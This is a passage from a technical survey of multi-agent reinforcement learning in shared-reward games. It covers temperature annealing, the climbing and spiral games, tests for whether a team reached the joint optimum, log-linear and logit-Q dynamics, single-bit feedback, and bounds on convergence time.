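Annealing, which starts with a high temperature and gradually reduces it, is meant to allow early exploration without permanent errors. McKelvey and Palfrey proved that logit equilibria approach a subset of the Nash equilibria as the error rate goes to zero, and that in generic games (all but exceptional cases) the logit formula selects a single Nash equilibrium. In the A/B game, the path that starts from random choice at a high temperature leads to both agents choosing A, but in the version with two kinds of B,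 it leads to B.

The exceptions matter for teams because many conventions are equally good. If choosing B together also earned 1, the path would stay at 50% until τ fell to 0.5 and then split towards the two conventions, and which one the team followed would depend on chance.

These results describe equilibria and do not apply to agents that are still learning while the temperature falls. For repeated play of a single game, Baudin and Laraki cite earlier proofs that smooth fictitious play with a vanishing temperature converges to exact equilibria. They leave open the extension to games with several states, and suggest looking for a temperature schedule that would guarantee convergence there. Their theorem therefore does not cover a team that keeps lowering its temperature towards zero.

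If a schedule lowers the temperature only a finite number of times, the agents follow the ordinary rule at a fixed temperature after the last reduction. Convergence under that rule doesn't depend on where they start, so a designer can use τ = 0.5, then 0.2, then 0.05, and keep the guarantee for τ = 0.05.

Letting the temperature fall to zero is especially difficult when the agents don't know the game. Suppose a team in the one-state game has settled on B. Both agents try A in the same round with probability of about $e^{-1.2/\tau}$. If the temperature in round $n$ is $c/\log n$, this probability is $n^{-1.2/c}$, and its sum over all rounds is infinite only if $c$ is at least 1.2. If $c$ is smaller, the team tries A/A only a finite number of times, and possibly never. Cooling is very slow even at $c = 1.2$, with the temperature still at 0.087 after a million rounds and 0.043 after a trillion.

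Annealing also makes the recorded frequencies misleading for a while, because they average over all past rounds. If a team plays 10,000 rounds at τ = 0.5 and its designers then reduce the temperature to 0.1, the agents choose A almost every time from then on. But after another 10,000 rounds, the recorded frequency of A is still only about 0.90, so an auditor should look at recent play separately.

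### Two studies of exploration and cooperation

Two studies from January 2026 seem to disagree about whether exploration helps agents cooperate. *How Exploration Breaks Cooperation in Shared-Policy Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Weng and Lee, 2026) found that exploration destroys cooperation. *Exploration stabilizes learning dynamics and promotes cooperation in stochastic games* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that a moderate amount of exploration makes cooperation the only stable outcome. Both used versions of the Prisoner's Dilemma, which is not an identical-interest game, so neither tests the convergence theorem for teams.

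Weng and Lee placed 900 agents on a 30 × 30 grid, where each played against its four neighbours. Agents received 1 each for mutual cooperation and 0 each for mutual defection. When one defected against a cooperator, the defector received 1 + D and the cooperator received −D, with D between 0.1 and 0.4. A single neural network selected actions for all 900 agents and learned from their pooled experience. Its only inputs were the last actions of the agent and each neighbour. The temperature fell steadily over 95,000 training steps, after which they measured cooperation for 5,000 steps at a fixed temperature of 0.1. They summarised each schedule by its average temperature during the first half of training, and ran each setting 30 times.

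With D = 0.25, cooperation stayed fairly high up to an average temperature of about 0.2 and then fell steadily. Every run used the same temperature in the test phase, so the decline came from what the network had learned, not from extra errors during the test. The values it assigned to cooperating and defecting became almost equal, although training remained stable.

Weng and Lee attribute the collapse to the shared network, which had to learn from agents whose behaviour kept changing but had no input showing the stage of training. Their best evidence is that cooperation no longer declined when they gave the network both the current temperature and a measure of training progress. They also split the agents into ten groups with separate networks, which changed how the results varied with exploration. This is weaker evidence because the groups cooperated much less to begin with, so Weng and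 Lee had to set the threshold for collapse at 15% cooperation for the groups, compared with 55% for the single network.

Geng and colleagues studied two agents, each with its own strategy and value estimates. In the good state of their game, cooperating costs an agent 1 and gives the other 5. Any defection sends both to a bad state, where they earn nothing and have a 5% chance of recovery at each step. With γ = 0.9, permanent cooperation is worth 40 to each agent in unnormalised terms. An agent that defects once gets 5 immediately and then about 11 in later rewards, even if both cooperate after the recovery. The best reply is therefore to cooperate with a cooperator and defect against a defector, so the game has two conventions, much like the A/B game.

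Exploration also had a similar effect. With an entropy weight of 0.5, both conventions were stable, and only about half of the starting strategies led to cooperation. At 1.5, the defecting convention had disappeared and every starting strategy led to cooperation. At 3 and 5.5, the agents' random choices undermined cooperation. These weights apply to unnormalised values, so they correspond to the effective weight τ/(1−γ), not τ.

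The amount of exploration doesn't explain the disagreement. Relative to the reward for mutual cooperation, exploration helped in Geng and colleagues' game at a level of about 0.38 (1.5/4), while cooperation in Weng and Lee's game began to decline at about 0.2. The two studies used different incentives and learners. Geng and colleagues' environment punishes defection directly, and exploration only had to move agents off the worse convention. In Weng and Lee's game, defection always pays more in the current round, so cooperation depended on what the network learned about neighbours' reactions, and exploration blurred that information. Smooth fictitious play can't lose information this way because it keeps a separate count for every state and agent, but a team that replaces those counts with a shared neural network might.

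## Checking whether the team reached the joint optimum

A team can pass every check so far and still earn much less than it could. Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, illustrated this with the climbing game, in which two agents have three actions each and always receive the same reward:

| | Agent 2: first | Agent 2: second | Agent 2: third |
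|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1: first** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1: second** | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| **Agent 1: third** | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The joint optimum is for both agents to choose their first action, which gives a reward of 11. The only other equilibrium in which neither agent randomises is for both to choose their second action, which gives a reward of 7.

Suppose both agents use classical fictitious play and initially believe their partner is equally likely to choose each action. Agent 1 then expects −6.33 from its first action, −5.67 from its second and 1.67 from its third. Agent 2 expects −6.33, −7.67 and 3.67. Both choose their third action and receive 5.

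Against a partner who always chooses the third action, agent 1 does better with its second, which gives 6. It doesn't switch at once, because it still gives some weight to the partner choosing the first action, in which case switching would lose 30. If the starting belief counts as much as one round of experience, agent 1 switches in round 9. Agent 2 could now get 7 by switching to its second action too, but it has seen agent 1 choose the third action eight times. It needs to see agent 1 choose the second action for 52 rounds before it switches, in round 61. Both agents are then playing best replies, and neither switches again.

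Claus and Boutilier saw play take the same route, from 5 to 6 to 7, in simulations of Q-learners that used the logit formula with a falling temperature. They also noted that agents take a long time to overturn a belief based on a lot of experience. In early experiments, basing beliefs only on recent rounds helped considerably, but a team that does this no longer has the shrinking update weights that the convergence theorem requires.

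Mild smoothing makes the switches gradual, but they still lead to the same outcome. At τ = 1, agent 1 starts trying its second action before round 9, and the frequencies settle near the equilibrium worth 7. Agent 2 still chooses its third action 27% of the time, because doing so lowers the reward by only 1, and the team averages 6.70. The probability that both agents try their first action in the same round is about 3 in 10²⁹. A high starting temperature wouldn't help either, because the third action is the best reply to a partner who picks at random.

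### Why neither agent notices

Once the team has settled on the joint action with reward 7, agent 1 values its three actions at −30, 7 and 0, and agent 2 values its own at −30, 7 and 6. Either agent would lose by switching alone, so the Nash gap is zero. Only a switch to the first action leads to the penalty of −30, and agent 2 loses just 1 by switching to its third. *QSIM* (2026), which still uses the climbing game as a test, wrongly describes any single deviation from this equilibrium as leading to that penalty.

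The reward of 11 has almost no effect on these values, because each agent weights it by how often its partner chooses the first action, a frequency close to zero. If the reward rose to 1,000 after the team had settled, both agents would still value their first action at about −30. Even if the reward had been 34 from the beginning, agents with uniform beliefs would have started with their third action and ended at a reward of 7.

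Claus and Boutilier point out that agents that keep a reward estimate for every joint action can learn the whole reward table and still stay at the worse equilibrium.

Garrido-Merchán gives a version with two actions, in which the agents receive 0 for matching on one action, K for matching on the other, and −P for a mismatch. With two actions and a shared reward, the convention with the higher reward (the payoff-dominant one) is always the safer one (the risk-dominant one) too, so the game lacks the conflict he describes between payoff dominance and risk dominance. A team that starts at the convention with reward 0 can stay there, but agents with uniform beliefs would choose the action that can yield K. In the climbing game, cautious agents can move away from the team's optimum because there is a third action.

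### Tests for a team that has settled

In a small game, the auditor can compute the joint optimum by treating the team as a single decision-maker. This requires the reward and transition probabilities for every joint action, which agents using the model-free rule already estimate. The auditor repeatedly replaces each state's value by

$$v_s \leftarrow \max_a\left[(1-\gamma)\,r_s(a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v_{s'}\right],$$

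where the maximum is over joint actions. The values approach the optimum from any starting point. In the two-state A/B game they approach 0.91 and 0.86.

One round of this calculation can show whether the team is at the optimum. The auditor computes the value $V_s$ of the team's current strategies, without the entropy bonus, and then checks whether any joint action in any state would give more than $V_s$ if the team played it once and then returned to its current strategies. If none would, the current strategies are jointly optimal. If the largest gain is $g$, the team falls short of the optimum by at most $g/(1-\gamma)$.

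For a team that always chooses B in the two-state game, playing A/A once in state 1 would raise the value from 0.546 to 0.586, a gain of 0.04. The gain in state 2 is 0.02. The larger gain means the team's value is at most 0.4 below the joint optimum, and the actual shortfall is 0.364. The test would find no gain if it changed only one agent's action.

Agents at a positive temperature always fall a little short of the optimum because they sometimes choose worse actions at random. To separate this loss from the loss due to a poor convention, the auditor can repeat the calculation with each agent's most likely action. In the climbing game at τ = 1, the team earns 4.30 less than the optimum. Random choices account for 0.30 of this and the convention for the other 4.

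The full calculation becomes impractical as teams grow, since 30 agents with two actions each have over a billion joint actions. The auditor can still test all 435 pairs of agents by changing both agents' actions together. Any gain proves that the team is not at the optimum, but a team can pass all these tests and still fall short of it. For example, suppose three agents share a reward of 1 when all choose A, 0.6 when all choose B and 0 otherwise. If the team has settled on B, switching one or two agents to A lowers the reward to 0, while switching all three raises it to 1.

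When nobody can calculate the optimum, an auditor can instead restart the learning process, varying the starting beliefs as well as the random seed. In the climbing game at τ = 1, the chance that two agents with uniform beliefs both open with their first action is about one in 70 million, so a thousand restarts from those beliefs would almost certainly all end at 7. An auditor might take this as evidence that 7 was the best the team could do.

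If each agent instead draws its starting belief uniformly at random, agent 1 opens with its first action in 18% of restarts and agent 2 in 16%. Both do so in about 3% of restarts, and with exact best replies they then stay at the optimum of 11. A hundred restarts would give them at least a 95% chance of finding the optimum. Finding it gets much harder with more agents. If each of ten agents had a 17% chance of drawing a suitable belief, all ten would do so in only one restart in 50 million.

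Starting the agents with strong beliefs in a particular joint action is more efficient. The climbing game needs only nine such restarts, one for each joint action, and one of them leads directly to the optimal payoff of 11.

The auditor can also instruct a settled team to play a different joint action. A few rounds will reveal the reward of 11 but won't change what the agents do afterwards. If both agents have chosen their second action for 1,000 rounds, the auditor would have to prescribe the first for about 3,270 rounds before both preferred it. Resetting the stored frequencies is quicker, and the convergence theorem still applies afterwards because it holds from any starting beliefs.

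One agent could in principle lead the other to the optimum by deliberately choosing its first action. Suppose agent 2 does this after the team has received 7 per round for 1,000 rounds. The team then receives −30 per round for about 230 rounds, until agent 1 switches to its third action, and 0 for about 2,500 more, until agent 1 switches to its first. Compared with staying at 7, the team loses about 26,000 in total reward. The optimum yields 4 more per round, so the team needs another 6,500 rounds to recover the loss. Claus and Boutilier note that agents that heavily discount the future may not consider such a sacrifice worthwhile.

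### Optimistic agents

Designers can make a team more likely to reach the joint optimum by having each agent assume that its partner will cooperate. Garrido-Merchán calls such methods "equilibrium selection devices" because they change which equilibrium the team reaches, not how well its agents learn.

Claus and Boutilier tried three versions in a second game, the penalty game. Both agents receive 10 if they both choose their first action or both choose their third, and 2 if both choose their second. If one chooses the first and the other the third, both receive a penalty, which was −10 in this experiment. All other combinations give 0.

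- Fully optimistic agents valued each action by the best reward it could give. They did badly, because the first and third actions looked equally good and nothing helped the agents to choose the same one.
- Agents that also weighted this best reward by how likely the partner was to choose the matching action reached an optimum every time.
- Agents that used an even mix of the best possible reward and the ordinary expected reward also reached an optimum every time, and lost less along the way.

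Ordinary learners sometimes ended at 10 and sometimes at 2.

The right amount of optimism depends on the game. In the climbing game, full optimism works immediately, because each agent values its first action at 11 and there is only one optimum. The even mix fails from uniform beliefs, because agent 1 values its first action at 2.33 and its third at 3.33, so it still opens with the third. Both agents open with their first action only if the best possible reward has a weight above two thirds.

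*Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the same problem on a grid, where two agents get the highest reward by meeting at one location but lose 10 if either is slightly off. Ordinary learners tended to settle at a safer location with a lower reward, and optimistic updates made agents more likely to settle at the better one.

A designer can use optimism for a fixed period and then switch to smooth fictitious play. The convergence theorem applies from the switch onwards, as long as the agents have equal continuation payoffs at that point. *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry* (Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues, 2026) takes a similar approach with a different learning rule. The agents adjust for how their behaviour will affect what their peers learn, which raises the chance of getting close enough to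 a cooperative equilibrium to be drawn towards it. The adjustment then fades out, so the ordinary convergence guarantee applies again. Neither approach guarantees the optimum, because the first phase may still lead the team towards a suboptimal equilibrium.

### Log-linear learning

Log-linear learning, which Lawrence Blume introduced in 1993, does favour the joint optimum in the long run. It uses the same logit formula as smooth fictitious play, but agents respond to their partners' latest actions instead of the long-run frequencies of those actions. In each round, one randomly chosen agent may change its action, and all the others repeat theirs.

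With a shared reward $u$, the long-run share of time that the team spends on joint action $a$ is

$$\mu(a)=\frac{\exp(u(a)/\tau)}{\sum_{b}\exp(u(b)/\tau)}.$$

To see why, take two joint actions $a$ and $a'$ that differ only in the action of agent $i$. The team moves from $a$ to $a'$ if the random draw picks agent $i$, which has probability $1/N$ in a team of $N$, and agent $i$ then chooses its new action. The rate of moves from $a$ to $a'$ is therefore

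$$\mu(a)\cdot\frac1N\cdot\frac{\exp(u(a')/\tau)}{\sum_{c}\exp(u(c,a^{-i})/\tau)},$$

where the sum runs over agent $i$'s actions. Swapping $a$ and $a'$ leaves this expression unchanged, because the other agents' actions are the same in both. Moves in the two directions balance, so the distribution stays as it is.

In the climbing game at τ = 1, the team spends 97.3% of its time on the optimum and 1.8% on the equilibrium worth 7. Its average reward is 10.88. Smooth fictitious play at the same temperature stays near 7.

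The difference comes from how a partner reacts to an unusual action. Suppose both agents drift to their third actions, for a reward of 5. If agent 1 then tries its first action, the reward falls to 0, and agent 1 keeps playing that action until the random draw picks agent 1 again. If the draw picks agent 2 first, agent 2 responds with its own first action, and the team reaches 11 without incurring the penalty of −30. Under smooth fictitious play, by contrast, one unusual action barely changes the partner's estimate of how often the agent plays each action in the long run.

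A lower τ keeps the team at the optimum for more of the long run but delays its first arrival, so a designer has to weigh the two. Starting from 7, the team takes about 3,300 rounds on average to first reach the optimum at τ = 1, and about 2.8 million at τ = 0.5. At τ = 0.5, it spends 99.96% of its time there in the long run.

Maddux, Ouhamma and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Finite-time convergence to an ε-efficient Nash equilibrium in potential games*, proved the first bound on the waiting time that covers potential games in general, including every one-state game with a shared reward. The bound grows exponentially with the number of agents, which they consider unavoidable because finding a nearly optimal joint action is NP-complete. For ten agents with four actions each, rewards between 0 and 1, and a best joint action that beats the next best by 0.1, the bound for getting within 0.1 of the optimum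 is more than 10³⁰⁰ rounds. A particular team may be far quicker, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

Maddux and colleagues also showed that log-linear learning tolerates slightly noisy rewards. In another version, the agent whose turn it is compares only two actions, which requires less information and takes about as long.

Log-linear learning is still largely independent, because the agents don't exchange plans and each responds to its own payoffs. But the agents need a way to determine which one updates next. A shared random number generator is enough if they stay synchronised.

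### Logit-Q dynamics

With several states, the agents' payoffs also depend on what the team does later. Muhammed Sayin and Onur Unlu developed logit-Q dynamics to extend log-linear learning to this case. Each agent keeps a value $Q(s,a)$ for every state and joint action. When the team visits a state, one randomly chosen agent plays a logit response to the actions the others took on the last visit, and the others repeat those actions.

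*Episodic Logit-Q Dynamics for Efficient Learning in Stochastic Teams* (Unlu and Sayin, 2023) presents a version in which the agents know the rewards and transition probabilities. They divide time into increasingly long episodes and keep the Q-values fixed within each one. Each state therefore remains the same one-shot game throughout an episode, which gives log-linear learning time to favour the best joint action in that state. At the end of the episode, the agents compute a new value for each state and use it to update the Q-values. If the state values are close to the values of the best joint actions, this update approximates the central planner's calculation.

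The agents can calculate a state's value in two ways. If they average over everything they played during the episode, random choices pull the value down. Unlu and Sayin proved that the resulting error in the Q-values is eventually at most

$$\frac{\tau\log|A|}{1-\gamma},$$

where $|A|$ is the number of joint actions and rewards are on their original scale, without the factor 1−γ. If the agents instead use the value of the joint action they played most often, the error goes to zero at any fixed positive temperature. The long-run distribution explains why. Its most frequent joint action is the one with the highest payoff, even if the team often plays others.

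Donmez and colleagues removed the need to divide play into episodes or to know the game in advance. After each step, agents update only the Q-value of the joint action they just played, using their own reward and the next state. The step sizes for the Q-values shrink faster than those for the action frequencies, so the Q-values hardly change while play adjusts to them. The agents must still observe the state and everyone's actions, and the game must keep returning to every state.

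In the two-state A/B game, the choice between averaging and the most frequent joint action affects how high the designer can set τ, and therefore how soon the team leaves B. With averaging, Donmez and colleagues' bound guarantees a normalised payoff within 0.05 of the optimum only if τ is below about 0.0019. At that temperature, a team settled on B would need more than 10¹⁵⁰ visits to state 1 to leave, because it loses 0.68 in discounted reward from a mismatch there. If the agents use the most frequent joint action, the designer can set τ = 0.1 without adding a permanent error, and the team leaves B after about 1,800 visits to state 1.

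In both papers, each agent also independently changes its action with a small probability on every visit. No one has to assign turns, but several agents occasionally change at once, which adds a further error. Lowering the probability reduces this error but slows learning.

Unlu and Sayin tested their rules with five agents, five states and five actions per agent, at τ = 0.001. The state values approached the optimum in all 20 runs of each version, and a run took about a minute on a laptop. These results are weak evidence that the rules can escape a poor convention. At that temperature, getting past a temporary loss of 0.1 would take on the order of $e^{100}$ revisions, so the runs must have approached the optimum without needing to get past such a loss.

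Donmez and colleagues' simulation is more informative in this respect because it used τ = 0.05, at which an agent takes hundreds of revisions to accept a loss of 0.3. They ran three agents with two actions each in a three-state game for a million steps, ten times for each of four versions. All four approached the optimal values, even though the agents began with different Q-values, which the proof doesn't allow. The versions that used the most frequent joint action reached the optimum itself.

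Unlu and Sayin consider their rules independent because no agent searches for the best joint action; each only compares its own actions, given what the others last did. This restriction may not be worth keeping in a team with a single designer. Agents that hold a complete table of joint values can each find the best joint action and play their part in it, using a fixed rule to break ties. Once the table is accurate, they reach the optimum immediately. Logit-Q dynamics make more sense when the agents don't know that they share an objective, or belong to different owners who want each agent to follow its own payoffs.

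### One bit of feedback

Smooth fictitious play and logit-Q dynamics both require agents to see one another's actions. In *Decentralized Optimal Equilibrium Learning in Stochastic Games via Single-bit Feedback* (Kiremitci, Donmez and Sayin, 2026), agents instead observe the state and their own rewards, and occasionally tell the others whether they are content. The same researchers introduced this idea for one-shot games in *Achieving Pareto Optimality in Games via Single-bit Feedback* (2025).

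The agents explore in phases. At the start of each phase, every agent randomly picks a deterministic stationary strategy, which assigns one action to each state, and follows it throughout the phase except for occasional random actions. Each agent uses its own rewards to estimate the value it gets from the team's combination of strategies. At the end of the phase, it broadcasts 1 for content or 0 for discontent.

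The message is deliberately random, with better outcomes more likely to produce a 1. In a team of $N$ agents with a shared payoff $U$, each can send 1 with probability $\xi^{(C-U)/N}$, where ξ is a number between 0 and 1 and $C$ is at least as large as the highest possible payoff. Since the agents randomise independently, the probability that all of them are content is

$$\left(\xi^{(C-U)/N}\right)^N=\xi^{\,C-U}.$$

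The best combination of strategies therefore gets unanimous approval most often. Each agent counts how often each of its own strategies was part of a unanimously approved combination, then commits to the one with the highest count.

In the climbing game, let $C = 11$ and $\xi = e^{-1} \approx 0.368$. When both agents pick their first action, both are certain to be content. When both pick their second, each is content with probability 0.135, and both are content with probability 0.018. The optimum accounts for 97.3% of the phases in which both agents are content, which is exactly its long-run share under log-linear learning at $\tau = 1$. But here the agents draw the optimum directly in one phase out of nine on average, so they don't have to leave a convention to find it. If their payoff estimates are accurate, 100 phases are almost certain to be enough.

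The full method also works for agents with different rewards. In that case, an agent sends 1 only if its strategy is close enough to a best reply, so the agents choose the best of the approximate equilibria. A team can skip this condition because its joint optimum is already an equilibrium.

Kiremitci and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total reward lost compared with playing the best equilibrium from the start. They proved that expected regret over $T$ steps is at most

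$$C_1+C_2\log T+C_3\,\varepsilon\,T,$$

where ε is the probability of a random action during exploration and the other constants depend on the game. The last term grows in proportion to time, so regret is logarithmic only if ε is zero or the errors don't change which strategies look best. Agents rate their strategies while their partners are making random errors, and may commit to a combination that is best only under those conditions. In the climbing game this would require ε to be above 0.4.

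The theorem's constants can be large. For a million steps of the climbing game, its formula requires about 340,000 exploration phases, though about 100 are enough in practice. A more fundamental limit is the number of combinations the agents have to sample. Three agents with three actions in each of three states have 19,683 combinations of deterministic strategies. In Kiremitci and colleagues' simulations of games this size, the agents explored for a million phases of 200 or 250 steps, and total welfare came close to the optimum. Ten agents with two actions in each of two states would have about a million combinations.

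The agents send little data. Four agents that all broadcast to one another send 12 bits per phase, or 1.5 megabytes over a million phases. At 200 steps per phase, however, a million phases take 200 million steps of play, during which the agents choose strategies at random and so earn little reward.

An online version spreads the exploration over time. Before each phase, every agent uses an extra bit to signal whether it requests exploration, and all of them explore if any agent requests it. Otherwise they play the strategies with the highest counts so far. The team benefits sooner from what it has learned, but takes longer to identify the optimum.

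The agents don't see one another's actions or rewards, but they aren't strictly independent learners, because they exchange messages and begin and end phases together. The phases must also be long enough for accurate estimates. The theorem also requires a single best combination of actions. If two friends found two cafés equally good, each would count about as many approvals for one café as for the other, and they could commit to different ones. Kiremitci and colleagues note that agents who could see one another's actions would avoid this, because they could count approvals for whole combinations. A designer who can't provide that information can break the tie by adding a small shared bonus for one café.

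## Estimating how long convergence takes

The convergence theorem gives no rate because its proof matches the agents' noisy behaviour to the smooth version only in the limit. The proof doesn't bound how soon the two become close or how long the smooth version takes to approach an equilibrium.

In one-state games, once play has settled on a single joint action, the frequencies approach it at a rate of 1/t. In the A/B game that opened with a mismatch, both agents choose A from the third round on, so the frequency of A after $t$ rounds is $1-1/t$. Bounding how long play takes to settle is harder, and Panageas and colleagues point out that Monderer and Shapley's theorem doesn't provide such a bound.

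Convergence time is easier to estimate when the temperature τ is high. In the one-state A/B game, if the partner's frequency of A changes by some amount, an agent's response changes by at most $L=0.4/\tau$ times that amount. Each round moves the frequencies $1/(t+1)$ of the way to the responses. If $L<1$, which requires τ > 0.4, the distance from equilibrium therefore shrinks at least as fast as $t^{-(1-L)}$, ignoring noise from random draws. At τ = 0.8 this rate is $t^{-1/2}$, so cutting the distance tenfold can take a hundred times as many rounds.

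Researchers know more about convergence rates in zero-sum games than in shared-reward games, where the worst case is far slower. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error of classical fictitious play in zero-sum games shrinks like $t^{-1/2}$. Markakis and Santorinaios (2026) report in *Do Not Discretize, Optimize* that this holds for some classes of games, but that in a 2025 counterexample the error shrinks only like $t^{-1/3}$. For smoothed responses, *Finite-Sample Guarantees for Learning Dynamics in Zero-Sum Polymatrix Games* (2024) gives explicit bounds in a class of zero-sum games.

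### A spiral of rewards

Panageas and colleagues constructed a shared-reward game in which classical fictitious play has to visit a long chain of joint actions before it reaches the equilibrium. With four actions per agent, the rewards are:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Row 1** | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| **Row 2** | 0 | 6 | 7 | 0 |
| **Row 3** | 0 | 5 | 0 | 4 |
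| **Row 4** | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Agent 1 chooses the row and agent 2 the column. The rewards from 1 to 7 spiral inwards from the bottom left corner. At each joint action on the spiral before 7, exactly one agent can improve the reward by switching alone, and only to the next number. The joint action with reward 7 is the joint optimum and the only equilibrium in which neither agent randomises.

If the agents open at the corner, their play goes as follows:

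| Rounds | Joint action | Reward | Number of rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Row 4, column 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2–3 | Row 1, column 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 4–10 | Row 1, column 4 | 3 | 7 |
| 11–37 | Row 3, column 4 | 4 | 27 |
| 38–173 | Row 3, column 2 | 5 | 136 |
| 174–989 | Row 2, column 2 | 6 | 816 |
| 990 onwards | Row 2, column 3 | 7 | No further switch |

The last wait shows why the process slows down. After round 173, column 2 would have earned agent 2 a total of 815 against agent 1's past actions. Column 3 would have earned nothing, because agent 1 had never played row 2. From round 174, each round adds 6 to column 2's total and 7 to column 3's, so column 3 gains only 1 per round and takes 816 rounds to overtake. Meanwhile, row 2 builds up its own lead, which would delay the next switch in a larger game.

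The same calculation gives 4.6 million rounds to reach the optimum with six actions per agent, and about 106 billion with eight. For $n$ actions, where $n$ is even, Panageas and colleagues proved that reaching an ε-equilibrium, for small enough ε, takes at least on the order of

$$4^n\left(\left(\tfrac n2-2\right)!\right)^4+\frac{1}{n\sqrt{\varepsilon}}$$

rounds. With 20 actions the first term is about 3 × 10³⁰. The result holds however the agents break ties. If they open with a random joint action, they start at the corner with probability $1/n^2$, so the expected time is still at least the bound divided by $n^2$.

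The joint actions along the way are not equilibria, because one agent could always gain 1 by switching. But the largest reward is $2n-1$, so in a large game the gain is relatively small, and play passes through a long sequence of near-equilibria. With 20 actions, the gain is 1/39 of the largest reward, so a designer who tolerates an error of 3% would accept any of these joint actions.

### Whether smoothing shortens the wait

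Smooth fictitious play belongs to a family of rules called follow-the-regularised-leader. After $t$ rounds, an agent using such a rule chooses the probabilities $x$ that maximise

$$\sum_{s=1}^{t}\langle x,u_s\rangle-\frac{1}{\eta_t}R(x),$$

where $u_s$ lists what each of its actions would have earned in round $s$, $R$ is a regulariser that penalises concentrated strategies, and $\eta_t$ is the step size. Smooth fictitious play maximises the average past payoff plus τ times the entropy. Multiplying by $t$ turns the average into a total, so in this notation $R$ is minus the entropy and $\eta_t=1/(\tau t)$.

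Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues proved in *(Doubly) Exponential Lower Bounds for Follow the Regularized Leader in Potential Games* (2026) that these rules can also take exponential time. Their result covers every regulariser that treats all actions alike, including Shannon entropy, and step sizes of $1/t^{\alpha}$ with $0 \le \alpha < 1$. In a two-player game where each player has $m$ actions, reaching an equilibrium to within an error that shrinks polynomially in $m$ can take $2^{\Omega(m\log m)}$ rounds, where Ω leaves out a constant factor.

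Anagnostides and colleagues had to change the payoff matrix, because regularised agents normally start with equal probabilities on all actions. In the four-action spiral, agents with uniform beliefs start at row 2 and column 2, and reach the reward of 7 by the third round if they play best replies. The change adds a row and a column with large penalties, which make every action except the first look bad at the start, so the agents begin at the outer end of the spiral.

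Smooth fictitious play at a fixed temperature has α = 1, just outside the range the theorem covers. The proof relies on one agent completing its switch before its partner reacts. The switch takes about $t^{\alpha}$ rounds and the reaction takes a number of rounds proportional to $t$, so when α = 1 the two times are no longer clearly separated.

The wait is still exponential at a low enough temperature. In a run of any fixed length, the probability that an agent ever deviates from a best reply goes to zero as τ falls, so a team that starts at the corner of the spiral will almost certainly follow it to the end. A moderate temperature shortens the waits somewhat. With the history above up to round 173 and τ = 0.1, agent 2 would start choosing column 3 a tenth of the time after about 637 more rounds, instead of switching after 816.

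The bound for classical fictitious play is doubly exponential in the number of agents. Anagnostides and colleagues gave each of $n$ agents two actions, so the joint actions are the corners of an $n$-dimensional cube, and one agent switching actions is a move along an edge. They placed increasing rewards along a "snake", a path that never comes next to an earlier part of itself, and gave every other corner a reward of 0. The agents again have no shortcuts. The longest snakes contain a fixed fraction of the $2^n$ corners, and the agents spend at least $(k-1)!$ rounds at the $k$th corner of the snake. With six agents, there are only 64 joint actions, but the longest snake contains 27 of them, and the agents spend more than 10²⁵ rounds at the last corner before the optimum.

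This result doesn't carry over directly to the rule in the convergence theorem, and whether it extends to regularised rules is an open question. The result also concerns agents that respond to the record of their partners' joint actions, while Baudin and Laraki's agents track each partner's action frequencies separately. The two versions differ when there are more than two agents.

Anagnostides and colleagues also proved an upper bound for agents that take turns and change strategy only when they gain at least ε by doing so. Each change raises the common payoff by at least ε, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, there can be at most 1/ε changes. But the wait before each change can multiply the elapsed time by a factor of order 1/ε, and the resulting bound is still exponential in $1/\varepsilon^2$.

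### Forgetting old payoffs

The lower bounds depend on agents giving old rounds as much weight as recent ones. Cen, Chen and Chi (2022), in *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games*, studied a rule without this problem. Each agent starts with equal probabilities and updates them by

$$\pi_{t+1}(a)\propto\pi_t(a)^{1-\eta\tau}\exp\left(\eta\,r_t(a)\right),$$

where $r_t(a)$ is the expected payoff of action $a$ against the partners' current strategies and η is a constant step size. Applying the update repeatedly shows that a payoff from $k$ steps ago has weight $(1-\eta\tau)^k$. For two agents at τ = 0.1, the step size that Cen and colleagues use is 0.33, so the weight of an old payoff halves about every 21 steps. An action that was poor a thousand steps ago starts almost level with the others.

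Without the entropy term, old observations keep their full weight. The rule then becomes multiplicative weights, a follow-the-regularised-leader rule, so the exponential lower bound applies. With the entropy term, the agents explore and also gradually forget old observations. In smooth fictitious play, the term does not limit memory, because the frequencies still average over all past play.

The proof uses the sum of the common payoff and the entropy bonus. If the step size is small enough, every simultaneous update raises this sum by an amount that depends on how far the strategies moved. The sum is bounded, so the strategies can't keep moving far. Because the agents forget, strategies that have nearly stopped moving must be close to best responses.

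For identical-interest games with rewards between 0 and 1, the average Nash gap falls to ε within about $1/\varepsilon^4$ steps, up to constants and logarithms. To achieve this, the designer sets $\tau=\varepsilon/(2\log|A|)$, where $|A|$ is the number of actions per agent. The bound doesn't grow with the number of agents, and grows only logarithmically with the number of actions. For two agents with 20 actions each, it gives about 7.5 billion steps for an average gap of 1/39, far fewer than the 3 × 10³⁰ rounds in the spiral.

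The bound greatly overestimates convergence time for small games. In the one-state A/B game with ε = 0.1, it gives about 900,000 steps, but the gap falls below 0.1 after 15 steps and stays there. Sun and colleagues' result gives faster, linear convergence under much stronger regularisation.

The main obstacle to using the rule is that each agent needs the exact expected payoff of every one of its actions, which it can't determine from one noisy reward. The proof also covers only one-state games, and Cen and colleagues left the extension to several states open.

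### Policy gradient with several states

*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) proves convergence rates for games with several states. Each agent calculates how a small change in its action probabilities would affect its own discounted reward, adjusts them in the direction that increases that reward fastest, and projects the result back onto valid probabilities. In a Markov potential game, these separate steps together make one gradient ascent step on the shared potential function. The agents respond to their partners' current strategies, so they don't have to outweigh a long record of past play.

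With exact gradients, Leonardos and colleagues guarantee an ε-equilibrium at some point in the first

$$T=\frac{16\,n\gamma D^2SA\,\Phi_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2}$$

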